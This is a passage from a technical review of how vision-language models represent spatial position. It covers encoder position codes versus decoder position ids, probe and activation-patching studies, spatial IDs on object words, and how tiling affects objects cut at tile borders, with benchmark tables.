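*Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* attributes spatial errors more directly to the decoder's input format, arguing that they are closely tied to flattening the image into a sequence with one-dimensional positions, as well as to CLIP-style encoders. Cui and colleagues reply that the evidence comes from retraining versions of LLaVA-1.5, and that two-dimensional rotary codes helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others. The two positions are compatible, because a better input format might help a model learn spatial skills even if today's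 models get left and right almost entirely from their encoders.

### Answers about up and down

The encoder's code has a less consistent effect on vertical questions. Mirroring its row numbers changed 51.4% of the up-down answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 51.5% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 69.8% in InternVL3-2B. If mirroring only disrupted the model and made it answer at random, about 50% of these two-option answers would also change. But disruption doesn't fully explain the results in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B, where mirroring changed 20 and 27 percentage points more answers than the most disruptive of the other row scrambles that Cui and colleagues tried.

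Decoder-side edits affect up-down answers more than left-right answers. Mirroring the height ids changed 12.1% of the up-down answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Reversing the order of the rows changed 20.8%, compared with about 11% for a shift or a random shuffle of the rows. Some of the difference could come from vertical information in the token order, but the evidence is weak. In the 3B version, only about half of the changed answers matched those for a truly flipped image.

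Image content is also a better clue to vertical position than to horizontal position. A lamp is usually above a floor, but a cup can be on either side of a plate. On What'sUp, the vertical options are "on" and "under", which describe support as well as height, and a cup resting on a table still touches it when the photograph is upside down. Flipping the image itself vertically left 28% to 50% of these answers unchanged in the three models tested, while flipping it horizontally left at most 4% of the left-right answers unchanged. What'sUp therefore can't test vertical position separately from support.

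### Shuffling all the visual tokens

A mirror keeps neighbouring tokens next to each other, but a random shuffle of the whole sequence scatters them. The shuffle changes the token order and the decoder ids together. It happens after the encoder has run, so each vector still contains whatever position information the encoder gave it.

Cui and colleagues cite an experiment in which shuffling LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens barely changed its accuracy on CV-Bench. Shuffling sharply lowered accuracy on a synthetic benchmark without semantic shortcuts, which are clues such as where a lamp usually stands. An average over CV-Bench can also hide a loss of layout information because its two-dimensional part has more questions about counting (788) than about spatial relations (650).

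The result on the synthetic benchmark shows that LLaVA-1.5's decoder can depend on token positions. It is less clear why mirroring had so little effect. Shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because What'sUp uses controlled arrangements of objects, and mirroring the decoder's ids changed at most 1.5% of the left-right answers there. The models differ, and a full shuffle is much more destructive than mirroring because it can break up an object as well as move it.

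Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, measured how shuffling affects two other tasks. In one, the model listed the objects in an image, and an answer counted as correct if it included the right name. In the other, the model gave the coordinates of a box around a named object. The test set had 2,248 objects, and the researchers kept only cases in which the models stopped reporting an object once it was removed from the photograph. This excluded objects a model could guess from the background.

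| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drawing boxes** | | | |
| Original order | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| All visual tokens shuffled | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Only the object's tokens shuffled | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| **Naming objects** | | | |
| Original order | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| All visual tokens shuffled | 62.4% | 67.0% | 81.2% |

A full shuffle nearly eliminated correct boxes but hardly affected naming, which improved slightly in both LLaVA models. The small effect on naming makes sense because naming an object doesn't require locating it. A visual token that looks like a dog is evidence of a dog wherever it appears in the sequence.

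The boxes are more informative. If the decoder could read an object's coordinates from the object's vectors alone, shuffling wouldn't matter, because it leaves the vectors unchanged. The decoder evidently also needs those vectors to be in the right positions. In LLaVA-1.5, shuffling tokens within the object made almost no difference, so the region the tokens occupy matters more than how the object's parts are arranged inside it.

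InternVL3.5 lost about half its accuracy under the same within-object shuffle. This result is harder to interpret because the model ran with up to six tiles and a thumbnail, so its sequence contained more than one view of each object. LLaVA-1.5's result is better evidence of how a model handles a single untiled image.

### Relations and coordinates

Answering a left-right question requires much less precision than predicting a box. Schaumlöffel and colleagues scored each box by intersection over union, the area the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The localisation score is the average success rate at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

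If an object covers 6 × 6 patches and the predicted box is one column too far to the right, the predicted and true boxes share 30 patches and together cover 42. The ratio, 0.71, passes two of the three thresholds. If the predicted box is two columns off, the boxes share 24 of 48 patches, and the ratio of 0.5 passes none. An answer about left and right would still be correct with either error unless the two objects were very close together.

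A rough signal from the encoder may therefore be enough to judge a relation, while drawing a box may also require the exact place of each token in the sequence. This fits Liu and colleagues' experiment: when they replaced an object's visual tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually could no longer box the object but could still give its relation to another object. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* offers a possible reason: the encoder spreads its spatial signal across all the visual tokens, including those of the background. The remaining tokens could then contain enough information to answer "left" or "right", but not enough to find the object's edges.

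Huang and colleagues' pruning results for LLaVA-1.5 also suggest that the decoder's position ids matter for locating things. Cui and colleagues suggest that this could fit with their own result if the ids help the decoder select or locate tokens without determining which side is left.

However, a box test by Cui and colleagues is evidence against a strict division of labour. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to box objects from descriptions such as "the man on the left", in images with a similar object on the other side. After they mirrored the encoder's columns, 57.3% of the model's boxes matched the box it drew for the truly flipped image, at an intersection over union of at least 0.5, compared with 3.8% without the edit. Mirroring the decoder's width ids also gave 3.8%. With the encoder's columns mirrored, the model usually chose the other object and gave its coordinates as if the image were flipped,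 so both the choice and the coordinates depended on the encoder's code.

This difference may be between models rather than tasks. Qwen2.5-VL's decoder gets almost no horizontal information from its width ids, so it must get column positions from another source. In LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3, the decoder's running position number changes with every step along a row, which gives the decoder a precise source of horizontal position. Cui and colleagues ran their box test only on Qwen2.5-VL. Running it on InternVL3 with a single tile would be more informative, because that model's left-right answers barely change when its decoder ids are mirrored. If mirroring the ids moved its boxes to the opposite side, the model would be using different sources for relations and coordinates.

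## How do decoders recover a grid from an unmarked sequence?

In LLaVA-1.5, the patch in row 5, column 7 enters the decoder as visual token 127, since 5 × 24 + 7 = 127. Nothing in the sequence marks where row 5 begins, but to draw a box around an object there, the model has to convert the token's position in the sequence into two coordinates. Several groups have looked for this conversion inside the decoder and traced how location information reaches the words of the question. They disagree about whether the decoder builds the grid itself or gets it from the encoder.

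### Reading a patch's position at each layer

Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained linear probes on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on InternVL3.5-8B to predict each visual token's row or column. They trained separate probes for the projector and for each layer of the encoder and decoder, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs for training and 10,000 for testing.

The probes could read position from the encoder's early layers, but most of this information was gone by its last layers. Accuracy was low at the start of the decoder and then rose quickly. It peaked around layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5, according to the main text by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, though their supplement swaps the two LLaVA layer numbers. Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement and found peaks near layer 14 in the 7B model, layer 12 in the 13B model and layer 10 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

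A rise in probe accuracy across a decoder's layers may not mean that the decoder is working out the grid. Rotary position codes would produce a similar curve anyway, because they bring position into a token's vector only as attention mixes in other tokens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* reports this pattern in Qwen2-VL's encoder, where the rotary code supplies the true row and column from the start. A probe that classified a square's position as left, middle or right scored 29% at layer 0, 91% at layer 5 and 100% at layer 10. In Gemma 3, whose encoder adds learned position vectors to the patches, the same probe scored 100% at layer 0.

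A high probe score also doesn't show that the decoder has computed rows and columns. In LLaVA-1.5's fixed grid, token 127 is always in row 5, column 7. If the decoder's vectors only identified a token's place in the sequence, the probe could still learn which column each place belongs to. To check for this, one could train a column probe on the top half of the image and test it on the bottom half. The probe should still work if the decoder represents a column the same way in every row, but should fail if the probe has only memorised the column for each place.

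### Do the corners mark the row boundaries?

After the projector, position was hard to read except at the four corners of the image. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that these corner signals are enough for the decoder to infer approximate row boundaries, which they call "line breaks". At the layer where position was easiest to read, the probes did better on tokens at the inferred boundaries than on other tokens. The researchers conclude that the decoder uses the boundary tokens as anchors to reconstruct the layout.

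In principle, the corners could supply the width. In LLaVA-1.5 the top-left corner is token 0 and the top-right corner is token 23, so rows must be 24 tokens long, and each new row starts at a multiple of 24. The causal mask prevents patches above the last row from attending to the lower corners (tokens 552 and 575), so those patches would have to get the grid from the top two corners, while the question's tokens could use all four.

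The evidence for this account comes only from probes. Schaumlöffel and colleagues did not move or overwrite the corner tokens to test whether doing so stopped the decoder from recovering the rows. The corners might also be easy to classify for reasons unrelated to how the decoder works. A classifier can confuse column 12 with neighbours on both sides but column 0 with a neighbour on only one side, and a corner has this advantage for both its row and its column. LLaVA-1.5 also pads images to a square, so the corners of any non-square photograph are blank, and position may be easier to classify where there is no image content to obscure it.

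LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 have little need to infer row width from corners, because row length is fixed in LLaVA-1.5's grid and in InternVL3.5's tiles. Corner anchors would be more useful in a model such as LLaVA-UHD v3, which accepts images of many shapes and adds no row markers. Researchers could test for them directly in that model by copying the top-right corner's vector to an earlier position in the top row. If the decoder infers width from the corners, its bounding boxes should shift as if the rows were shorter.

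### Objects as containers

To draw a box, a model also needs to know which tokens belong to the object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose that the decoder groups these tokens into a "container" whose outer limits set the box, regardless of how the tokens are arranged inside it.

They tested this by enlarging objects inside the model. They copied randomly chosen tokens from an object into the ring of tokens around it, so a face might gain an eye below its mouth. An object of 6 × 6 tokens would become 8 × 8 with one added ring and 10 × 10 with two. With one ring, the predicted boxes best matched the true box enlarged by one token on each side, and with two rings, they best matched the true box enlarged by two.

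A second experiment replaced parts of the object with an average visual vector. The table gives the localisation scores.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Object without its outer ring | 31.7% | 43.7% | 72.4% |
| Whole object | 5.9% | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Object and one surrounding ring | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.8% |

The boxes stayed mostly accurate without the interior but not without the outer ring. Liu and colleagues found the same in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where replacing the interior left the score at about 84.5%. But the arrangement of an object's tokens does matter in some models. Shuffling them halved InternVL3.5's box accuracy.

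A container can't replace a grid, because it groups the tokens that belong to an object, such as a dog, but the decoder still has to convert the positions of the outermost tokens into coordinates.

To find where this happens, Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran the models on a photograph and on a copy with the object painted out. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the first run into the second and measured how far this restored the model's confidence in the right answer. Very few heads had much effect. In LLaVA-1.5, most of those that did were in layers 11 to 16, close to where position was easiest to read. In InternVL3.5, most were in layers 16 to 22, although position was easiest to read at layer 7. Position can evidently be easy to read many layers before the model uses it to draw a box.

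The attention heads that mattered for predicting bounding boxes were mostly different from those that mattered for recognising the object. But disabling the recognition heads also made the boxes much less accurate, which suggests that the decoder identifies an object before locating it.

### Locations attached to words

In a question such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the word "dog" can attend to the dog's patches. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found that object words pick up a location in this way. They call the part of the word's vector that holds the location a spatial ID, and they extract it as follows:

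1. Make synthetic images that show an object in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, and ask the same question about all of them.
2. Record the vector of the object's word at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the word's average vector over the 16 cells, which removes whatever doesn't depend on location.
4. Average the result over many objects.

If φ(o, i, j) is the vector for object o in cell (i, j), and φ̄(o) is its average over the cells, the spatial ID is

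Δ(i, j) = average over o of [φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o)].

Kang and colleagues did this for 11 models. In many of the models, the IDs from the middle layers formed an approximate grid when plotted. The vectors for the words "left" and "right" each lay closer to the IDs from the matching side of the image.

They also traced the layers at which an object's location passes from the image to the words. They ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, then copied activations from the mirrored run into the original run at one layer. Copying the visual tokens' activations changed the answer in early layers but had little effect later. Copying only the object words' activations changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers, while copying those of all the text tokens had a growing effect towards the final layers. The location therefore seems to pass from the visual tokens to the object words,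 and then to the rest of the text.

Editing the IDs also changed answers. Kang and colleagues added the ID for one side of the image to an object word and subtracted the ID for the opposite side. In the median model, this reversed the preference in just under 65% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. But they scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own vector, which is a large edit. The experiment with mirrored photographs is better evidence of normal processing because its activations come from real images.

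### Do spatial IDs come from the encoder's position code?

Kang and colleagues offer a simplified derivation of where the IDs come from. Suppose the vector of the patch at position p is the sum of a content part s and a position part Pψ(p), where ψ(p) is a position code and P is a fixed matrix. If the object word attends almost entirely to the object's patch, the attention head adds W(s + Pψ(p)) to the word's vector, where W is another fixed matrix. The content is the same wherever the object appears, so subtracting the average over positions removes it:

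Δ(p) ≈ WP[ψ(p) − ψ̄].

The spatial ID should therefore be a linear transformation of the position code. To test this, Kang and colleagues tried to predict the IDs from the position codes using only a few directions. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the IDs that the prediction accounts for.

| Model | Two directions | Three directions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.458 | 0.854 |
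| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.605 | 0.903 |

They suggest that the three directions are horizontal, vertical and radial (distance from the centre).

The fit is good, but it doesn't show that the IDs came from the encoder. Kang and colleagues fitted and scored the map on the same IDs, which cover only 16 locations. For Qwen2.5-VL, they generated the position code from the rotary embedding formula, so the test didn't involve the encoder's output. A decoder that recovered the grid on its own would also produce IDs that vary smoothly with row and column, and a position code would probably fit those equally well.

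Language models can in fact form similar IDs without an image. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, gave models the same scenes as pictures and as written descriptions, such as a list of three shapes from left to right. They also tested the original language models on which the vision-language models were built. In each case they swapped the location IDs of the two objects named in the question and counted how often the preferred answer reversed. These are the rates at the most effective layer:

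| Input | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | InternVL3.5-8B | Pixtral 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Description | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Description, original language model | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

A language model that has never received an image can't get these IDs from an encoder. The decoder may therefore learn to attach locations to nouns during its training on text, and training on images may teach it to get the locations from visual tokens instead.

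When the model is given a picture, the location encoded in its representation of a word depends on the visual tokens. When Song and colleagues replaced all the visual tokens with those from a scene with the two objects swapped, the locations encoded in the question's words shifted and many answers reversed. LLaVA-1.6 and Pixtral insert row separators, but the experiment replaced whole groups of visual tokens, so it can't show whether the separators contributed.

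### Why knowing the locations is not enough

"Is the cup left of the plate?" and "Is the plate left of the cup?" involve the same two locations but have opposite answers. Song and colleagues found a separate direction in the vectors of the object words that distinguishes the object being located from the one it is compared with. They estimated this direction on synthetic scenes and strengthened it while the models answered questions about What'sUp photographs. This raised the rate at which the models answered both versions of a question correctly by 0.5 to 8.8 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and input. Some spatial errors must therefore come from confusing the objects' roles, which a better grid wouldn't fix.

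LLaVA-1.5-7B shows even more clearly that readable positions don't guarantee correct answers. Liu and colleagues could read patch positions from its middle layers, but it chose the right relation in only 24.8% of their four-option questions, about as often as guessing would. The question format probably explains much of this failure, because Song and colleagues found that the same model scored 85.4% on two-option questions from What'sUp.

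Liu and colleagues compared when position becomes readable in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with when the model reaches its answer. They applied the model's output layer to the last token of the prompt after each layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. Position was easiest to read around layer 10, but answer accuracy stayed near chance until after layer 19 and then rose to about 97%.

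### Bands of position across the image

A spatial signal need not be on the object at all. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* describes tests with three coloured squares in a line and prompts such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". The researchers trained a probe on the squares' visual tokens, taken straight after the projector, to say whether each was on the left, in the middle or on the right. It was almost perfect on new images. When they applied it to the background, the tokens above and below each square got the same label as the square, roughly like this:

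```
L L L L   M M M M   R R R R
L # # L   M # # M   R # # R
L # # L   M # # M   R # # R
L L L L   M M M M   R R R R
```

These bands affect the answer. The researchers swapped the left and right bands with bands from a second image, chosen so that the colours stayed in place and only the position signal changed. Qwen2-VL-7B then named the square on the other side. Swapping the squares' own tokens, without the background, did not reliably change the answer.

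Most of a band would also have remained when Liu and colleagues replaced one object's tokens in Qwen2.5-VL. Replacing the ring of tokens around the object as well lowered accuracy on relations further, from 94.8% to 89.7%.

However, the bands may not hold everything the decoder needs. In the three models that Song and colleagues tested, replacing all the visual tokens reversed 51% to 69% of answers on average across the layers. Replacing only the two objects and the rows or columns through them reversed 5% to 34%.

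The bands are probably a by-product of the encoder's position code. With learned position vectors, patches in the same column share part of their vector from the start, and in Gemma 3 the bands are present before the first attention layer. With two-dimensional rotary embedding, patches in the same column have the same horizontal offset from an object, so they attend to it in similar ways. In Qwen2-VL the bands form over the first five to ten layers.

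### A backup order in the decoder

The same researchers then removed the encoder's position signal to test whether the decoder needed it. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the centre of an image, and took the background tokens from an empty image. The resulting vectors kept the colours but no longer encoded which square was on which side.

Accuracy in Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected from guessing among the three colours, so the decoder had evidently recovered part of the order. Exchanging the squares' own tokens now changed the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. The decoder therefore attaches an order to the objects themselves in its middle layers.

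This backup can come only from the tokens' places in the sequence or their position ids, because the edit removed the other sources. But the decoder doesn't need to recover a grid to provide it. In a horizontal line of squares the leftmost one enters the decoder first, and in a vertical line the topmost one does. The decoder can therefore answer from which square came first, without any information about row length. A further test fits this simpler explanation, because the decoder's signal, unlike the encoder's, carried almost only the squares' relative order.

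Pixtral was an exception among the five models, and it is also the one its developers describe as putting break tokens between rows. Exchanging bands had no effect at the projector or in the first seven decoder layers, and worked only in layers 8 to 17, where the backup also operates. The paper concludes that Pixtral's decoder appears to construct the order itself, with little help from the encoder.

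The experiment didn't edit the break tokens, so it doesn't show that they explain the result. Another possible explanation is that Pixtral remembers which square came first, a method that would work in this model too. The result is also less certain than the others, because Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly and removing the encoder's signal didn't consistently lower its scores.

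### Is position formed in the encoder or the decoder?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the decoder reconstructs position rather than relying on position information from the encoder. But Cui and colleagues found that mirroring only the encoder's position code reverses most answers about left and right. Mirroring it could not have changed the answers if the encoder's position information had disappeared before the decoder. One group studied InternVL3.5 and the other its predecessor, InternVL3, so a difference between models can't fully explain the conflict.

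The most likely explanation is that the probes missed a coarse signal because they had to predict the exact column, which is much harder than predicting a side. Suppose a LLaVA-1.5 token's vector narrows its column down to a range of seven. A probe that picks at random within that range will be right about 14% of the time. But if the range is columns 1 to 7, the vector still places the token in the left third of the image with certainty. This would explain how position could seem to disappear in one study while a three-way probe was almost perfect in another, although the second study also used other models and much simpler images.

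The probes also examined one token at a time, whereas a decoder can combine weak signals from the many tokens in the bands.

The encoder can determine which side an object is on while the decoder works out more exact coordinates. The shuffling results support this division in LLaVA-1.5, but the mirrored boxes are evidence against it in Qwen2.5-VL. At least for left and right, Schaumlöffel and colleagues seem wrong to conclude that the decoder works out coordinates instead of using the encoder's information.

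In the mirroring experiments, Cui and colleagues changed the source of the position signal but did not find where the model computes the relation. They suggest that the encoder's code sets the direction that the visual tokens carry, and that the decoder's middle layers pass it on to the answer. They did not test the whole chain, though the spatial IDs on object words are what one would expect to find partway along it. They also note that InternVL3's developers trained it with varying gaps between the position ids of visual tokens, which may have made its decoder rely little on those ids. Qwen3-VL gave the same result, though that explanation does not apply to it.

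To help settle the matter, researchers could train a position probe on a middle layer of the decoder as usual, then test it with the visual tokens shuffled before they enter the decoder. If the probe predicted each token's new position, the decoder would have built that position from the sequence. If it predicted the old position, the information would have come from the encoder. LLaVA-1.5 would be the best model to start with, because the case for reconstruction is strongest there and Cui and colleagues did not include it in their mirroring tests.

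## What happens to an object that a tile border cuts?

In a tiling model, the encoder's attention and position encoding both stop at the edge of a tile. If an object crosses that edge, the encoder processes each piece as part of a separate image, and the decoder receives the object in pieces. Researchers often cite this as a main drawback of tiling, but few have measured it directly, and one of the most relevant comparisons probably contains no cut objects.

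### What the model loses at each step

Suppose two side-by-side tiles have 16 × 16 visual tokens each, and a dog six tokens wide and six tall spans the border between them.

```
                    left tile      |      right tile
tile column:    12   13   14   15  |   0    1    2    3
image column:   12   13   14   15  |  16   17   18   19
content:         .  dog  dog  dog  | dog  dog  dog    .
```

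1. The model cuts the image. Tiles are a whole number of patches wide, so the border runs between patches and no pixels disappear.
2. The encoder processes each tile alone. In an untiled image, each of the dog's 36 tokens could receive information from the other 35. After the cut, each can receive it from only the 17 others in its own half. If the dog lay at the centre of a 2 × 2 grid, it would be in four pieces, and each token could receive information from only eight others.
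3. The encoder's position code puts the left half in columns 13 to 15 of one picture and the right half in columns 0 to 2 of another. The two halves therefore appear to lie at opposite edges, although they touch.
4. The model lists the tiles one after another, which puts neighbours across the border 241 positions apart. In the decoder, the right half can attend to the left half, but not the reverse.

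A tile tag can let the decoder treat column 0 of the right tile as the continuation of column 15 of the left one. But the tag takes effect only after the encoder has finished, so it can't restore the missing exchange between the tiles inside the encoder. Reassembling the tiles into one grid has the same limit, because it moves the vectors closer together without changing them.

The decoder can make up for some of the loss, because the question's tokens can attend to both halves of the object. Two groups of vectors that each look like part of a dog are still good evidence of a dog. Cut text is harder to recover, because part of a number can be a different valid number. *HiRes-LLaVA* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows a chart in which a border splits the number 1.14, and a tiling model called Monkey reads it as 1.4. In the same chart, the border separates the years from their percentages,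 and LLaVA-NeXT gives the 2017 value for 2014. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Identical pixels can produce very different vectors depending on what surrounds them. *ResVision* (2026) reports a test of this with the encoder of Qwen3.8. The test used 50 images of 16 × 16 tokens and encoded the same patch again in smaller and smaller crops, without enlarging it. With a crop of only 2 × 2 tokens, the similarity between the patch's old and new vectors fell from 1 to 0.389, compared with 0.264 for unrelated patches. The old vector was the closest match to the new one in only 28% of cases. The change should be smaller at a real tile border, because a tile is much larger than this crop and a patch at its border keeps its neighbours on one side.

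How often a border cuts an object depends on the object's size and the number of tiles. If an object of width w is placed at random inside an image of width W, one vertical line cuts it with probability w/(W − w). For an object a tenth as wide and a tenth as tall as the image, this is 11% per line, so a 2 × 2 grid cuts the object 21% of the time and a 3 × 3 grid 40%. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, found that a 2 × 2 split cut 9% to 19% of the objects in their test images. They sent the pieces to the models in separate requests, but the geometry is the same.

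### Objects on borders and objects inside tiles

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, EntityGrid-QA, to measure the effect of cutting. They placed a word, a number, a shape or a picture of an object in one of nine positions on a blank image. The image is exactly two tiles wide and two tiles high, so the model cuts it into four tiles without resizing it.

```
 1   |   3            1, 3, 7, 9: inside one tile
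     2
-4---5---6-           2, 4, 6, 8: on one border
     8
 7   |   9            5: on both borders
```

The multiple-choice questions ask what the object is, where one object is relative to another, and how many objects there are. For each position p, A(p) is the average accuracy over these three tasks. The main metric compares the average for the five border positions with the average for the four inside positions:

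Discrepancy = [A(2) + A(4) + A(5) + A(6) + A(8)] / 5 ÷ [A(1) + A(3) + A(7) + A(9)] / 4.

A value of 1 means the borders make no difference. Huang and colleagues also report the relative loss, which is 1 minus this ratio.

| Model | On a border | Inside a tile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 58.2% | 66.2% | 0.878 |
| Monkey | 57.4% | 63.2% | 0.908 |
| XComposer | 59.2% | 68.0% | 0.871 |
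| HiRes-LLaVA, 224-pixel tiles | 62.0% | 66.5% | 0.932 |
| HiRes-LLaVA, 336-pixel tiles | 61.0% | 65.5% | 0.931 |

The three existing models lost 6 to 9 points when objects fell on tile borders. HiRes-LLaVA, which adds a module that passes information between tiles, lost 4.5.

The benchmark has no untiled model for comparison, so another explanation is possible. The border positions are also the middle positions of the image, the inside positions are its corners, and some questions may be harder when an object is in a middle position. For instance, an object in the top left corner is easy to place, while one at the top centre is close to both "top left" and "top right". An untiled model might therefore show a gap too.

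HiRes-LLaVA's results make it less likely that this explains everything. Its 224-pixel version beat LLaVA-NeXT by 3.8 points on the borders but by only 0.3 inside the tiles, whereas a generally better model should have gained in both places. However, the two models had different training data, and Huang and colleagues did not test HiRes-LLaVA on EntityGrid-QA without its added module. The remaining 4.5-point gap could come from damage that the module does not repair or from the difficulty of the middle positions.

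A cleaner test would keep the object in the same place and move the border. An experimenter could add a blank strip to one side of the image so that the border falls beside the object, then give the original and padded images to both a tiling model and an untiled one. If only the tiling model did better on the padded image, the border would be responsible.

### Whole shapes in separate tiles

Sun and colleagues compared whole-image and tiled encoding while developing LLaVA-UHD v3. They trained two models with the same encoder, decoder and data, and allowed both to use images of up to about 1008 × 1008 pixels. One model encoded each image whole, and the other cut it into at most nine tiles of 336 × 336 pixels. On ShapeGrid, a set of about 4,000 synthetic images with questions about distance, position, area and number, the whole-image model scored 73.6% and the tiled model 62.6%.

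Cut objects don't explain this 11-point gap, because Sun and colleagues designed ShapeGrid to avoid them. They point out that cutting an object makes it harder to recognise as well as to locate, and they wanted to test spatial skill separately. They placed each shape in its own square of 336 × 336 pixels and arranged the squares in layouts that match the tiles. The tiled model therefore received whole shapes and still had trouble relating them to each other.

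A second set, called Sudoku, has 8,000 images with a red star in the middle of a 3 × 3 layout and other objects around it. The model has to give the direction from the star to one of them. The whole-image model did about equally well in all directions. The tiled model did worse on objects directly above, below, left and right of the star than on those in the corners, so its errors formed a cross:

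```
better   worse   better
worse    star    worse
better   worse   better
```

The meaning of the cross depends on where the tile borders fell. Each object almost certainly had its own tile, because a 3 × 3 layout of 336-pixel squares is 1,008 pixels wide and fits the nine-tile limit exactly. However, the paper explicitly states this alignment only for the smaller ShapeGrid layouts. If the model had instead cut these images into 2 × 2 tiles, the borders would have run through the middle row and column, and the cross would mark exactly the objects they cut.

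If so, the encoder gave every object nearly the same coordinates, close to the middle of its tile, and the decoder had to get the direction from the order of the tiles, a thumbnail, or separators between the tiles. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the tiled model had separators, but it probably did, because they say they followed LLaVA-UHD, which puts commas and newlines between its tiles. If it did, the markers weren't enough to prevent the errors. Otherwise, the result would be weak evidence about how well markers work.

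The cause of the cross is still unclear. Distance in the sequence doesn't explain it, because the tile to the left of the star comes immediately before the star's tile, while the top-left tile comes four places before the star's tile and gives better results. Sun and colleagues found that attention from the answer's tokens was weaker to objects in the cross than to objects in the corners, and they conclude that tiling makes spatial perception uneven. A model biased toward answers such as "top left" over answers such as "top" would also produce a cross. A table of the model's wrong answers would help to rule this out.

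Sun and colleagues also tested two finished models, asking for an object's row and column instead of its direction. Qwen2.5-VL, which encodes the whole image at once, was accurate everywhere. MiniCPM-o 2.6, which uses tiles, was much less accurate at the top and on the right. This supports the idea that tiling causes uneven errors, but the errors don't form a cross. MiniCPM-o's tiles may also not match the 3 × 3 layout, so tile borders could have cut some of the objects.

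### Does tiling lower scores on ordinary benchmarks?

If borders did serious damage to most images, whole-image encoding should win on ordinary benchmarks too. Three comparisons under matched training disagree about this.

| Comparison | Test | Whole image | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (LLaVA-UHD v3) | general benchmarks | 69.6 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-UHD v4, fourfold compression | eight benchmarks | 72.1 | 73.3 |
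| LLaVA-UHD v4, sixteenfold compression | eight benchmarks | 68.9 | 70.6 |
| Nemotron Nano V2 VL | ten benchmarks | 74.8 | 75.0 |

*LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the result for version 3. Fang and colleagues trained both designs with the same data and visual-token limit, and gave the tiled design a thumbnail. The tiled design scored higher on average in all four main settings, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Its lead was 2.2 points when they allowed four times as many tiles. The tiled design also led with MoonViT, an encoder trained on whole images at their native resolution. Fang and colleagues suggest that a tile lets the encoder focus on fine detail, which in a whole image competes with the rest of the scene.

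The tiled models' advantage came mostly from reading text, and they led by 3.6 to 5.5 points on OCRBench. None of the eight benchmarks specifically tests spatial relations, so these results are consistent with the large gap on ShapeGrid.

Part of tiling's advantage could also come from resizing. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* reports that a tiled model scored 84.5 on OCRBench and a whole-image model scored 82.8. The developers noticed that their tiling code sometimes enlarges small images considerably to fit the grid. When they enlarged the images in the same way without cutting them, the whole-image model's score rose to 85.3. The apparent advantage of tiling on this benchmark therefore came from the larger images.

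The enlargement didn't help everywhere. On the English part of OCRBench-V2, the tiled model scored 61.4 and the whole-image model 57.6, with or without the enlargement. On the Chinese part, the whole-image model led 45.3 to 40.5. The two designs differed in how they compressed visual tokens as well as in whether they cut the image.

Fang and colleagues set an upper limit on image size in their whole-image model, which may not have enlarged small images. Resizing could therefore also explain their OCRBench result, though their gap was two to three times as large as the one it explained at Nvidia.

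### The thumbnail as an uncut copy

The most common remedy is a thumbnail of the whole image, which shows every object uncut. Tiling models still use one. The model in *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), for example, cuts an image into up to nine tiles and adds a thumbnail.

Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish (2025), in *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning*, measured how much the thumbnail helps. They rebuilt Monkey's tiling method in the LLaVA framework and trained five versions, none with attention between tiles.

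| Tiles | Thumbnail | ScienceQA | GQA | TextVQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One view of the whole image | – | 71.3 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 78.6 |
| 2 × 2 | no | 73.5 | 50.8 | 39.8 | 81.9 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 78.2 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 81.5 |
| 3 × 3 | no | 66.1 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 33.0 |
| 3 × 3 | yes | 80.2 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 77.0 |

GQA is a benchmark of questions about objects and their relations in photographs. Without a thumbnail, the GQA score fell by 3 points with 2 × 2 tiles and by 16 points with 3 × 3 tiles. Adding the thumbnail brought both versions back to about the level of the single view. One would expect this if tile borders lower the score and an uncut copy of the image restores it.

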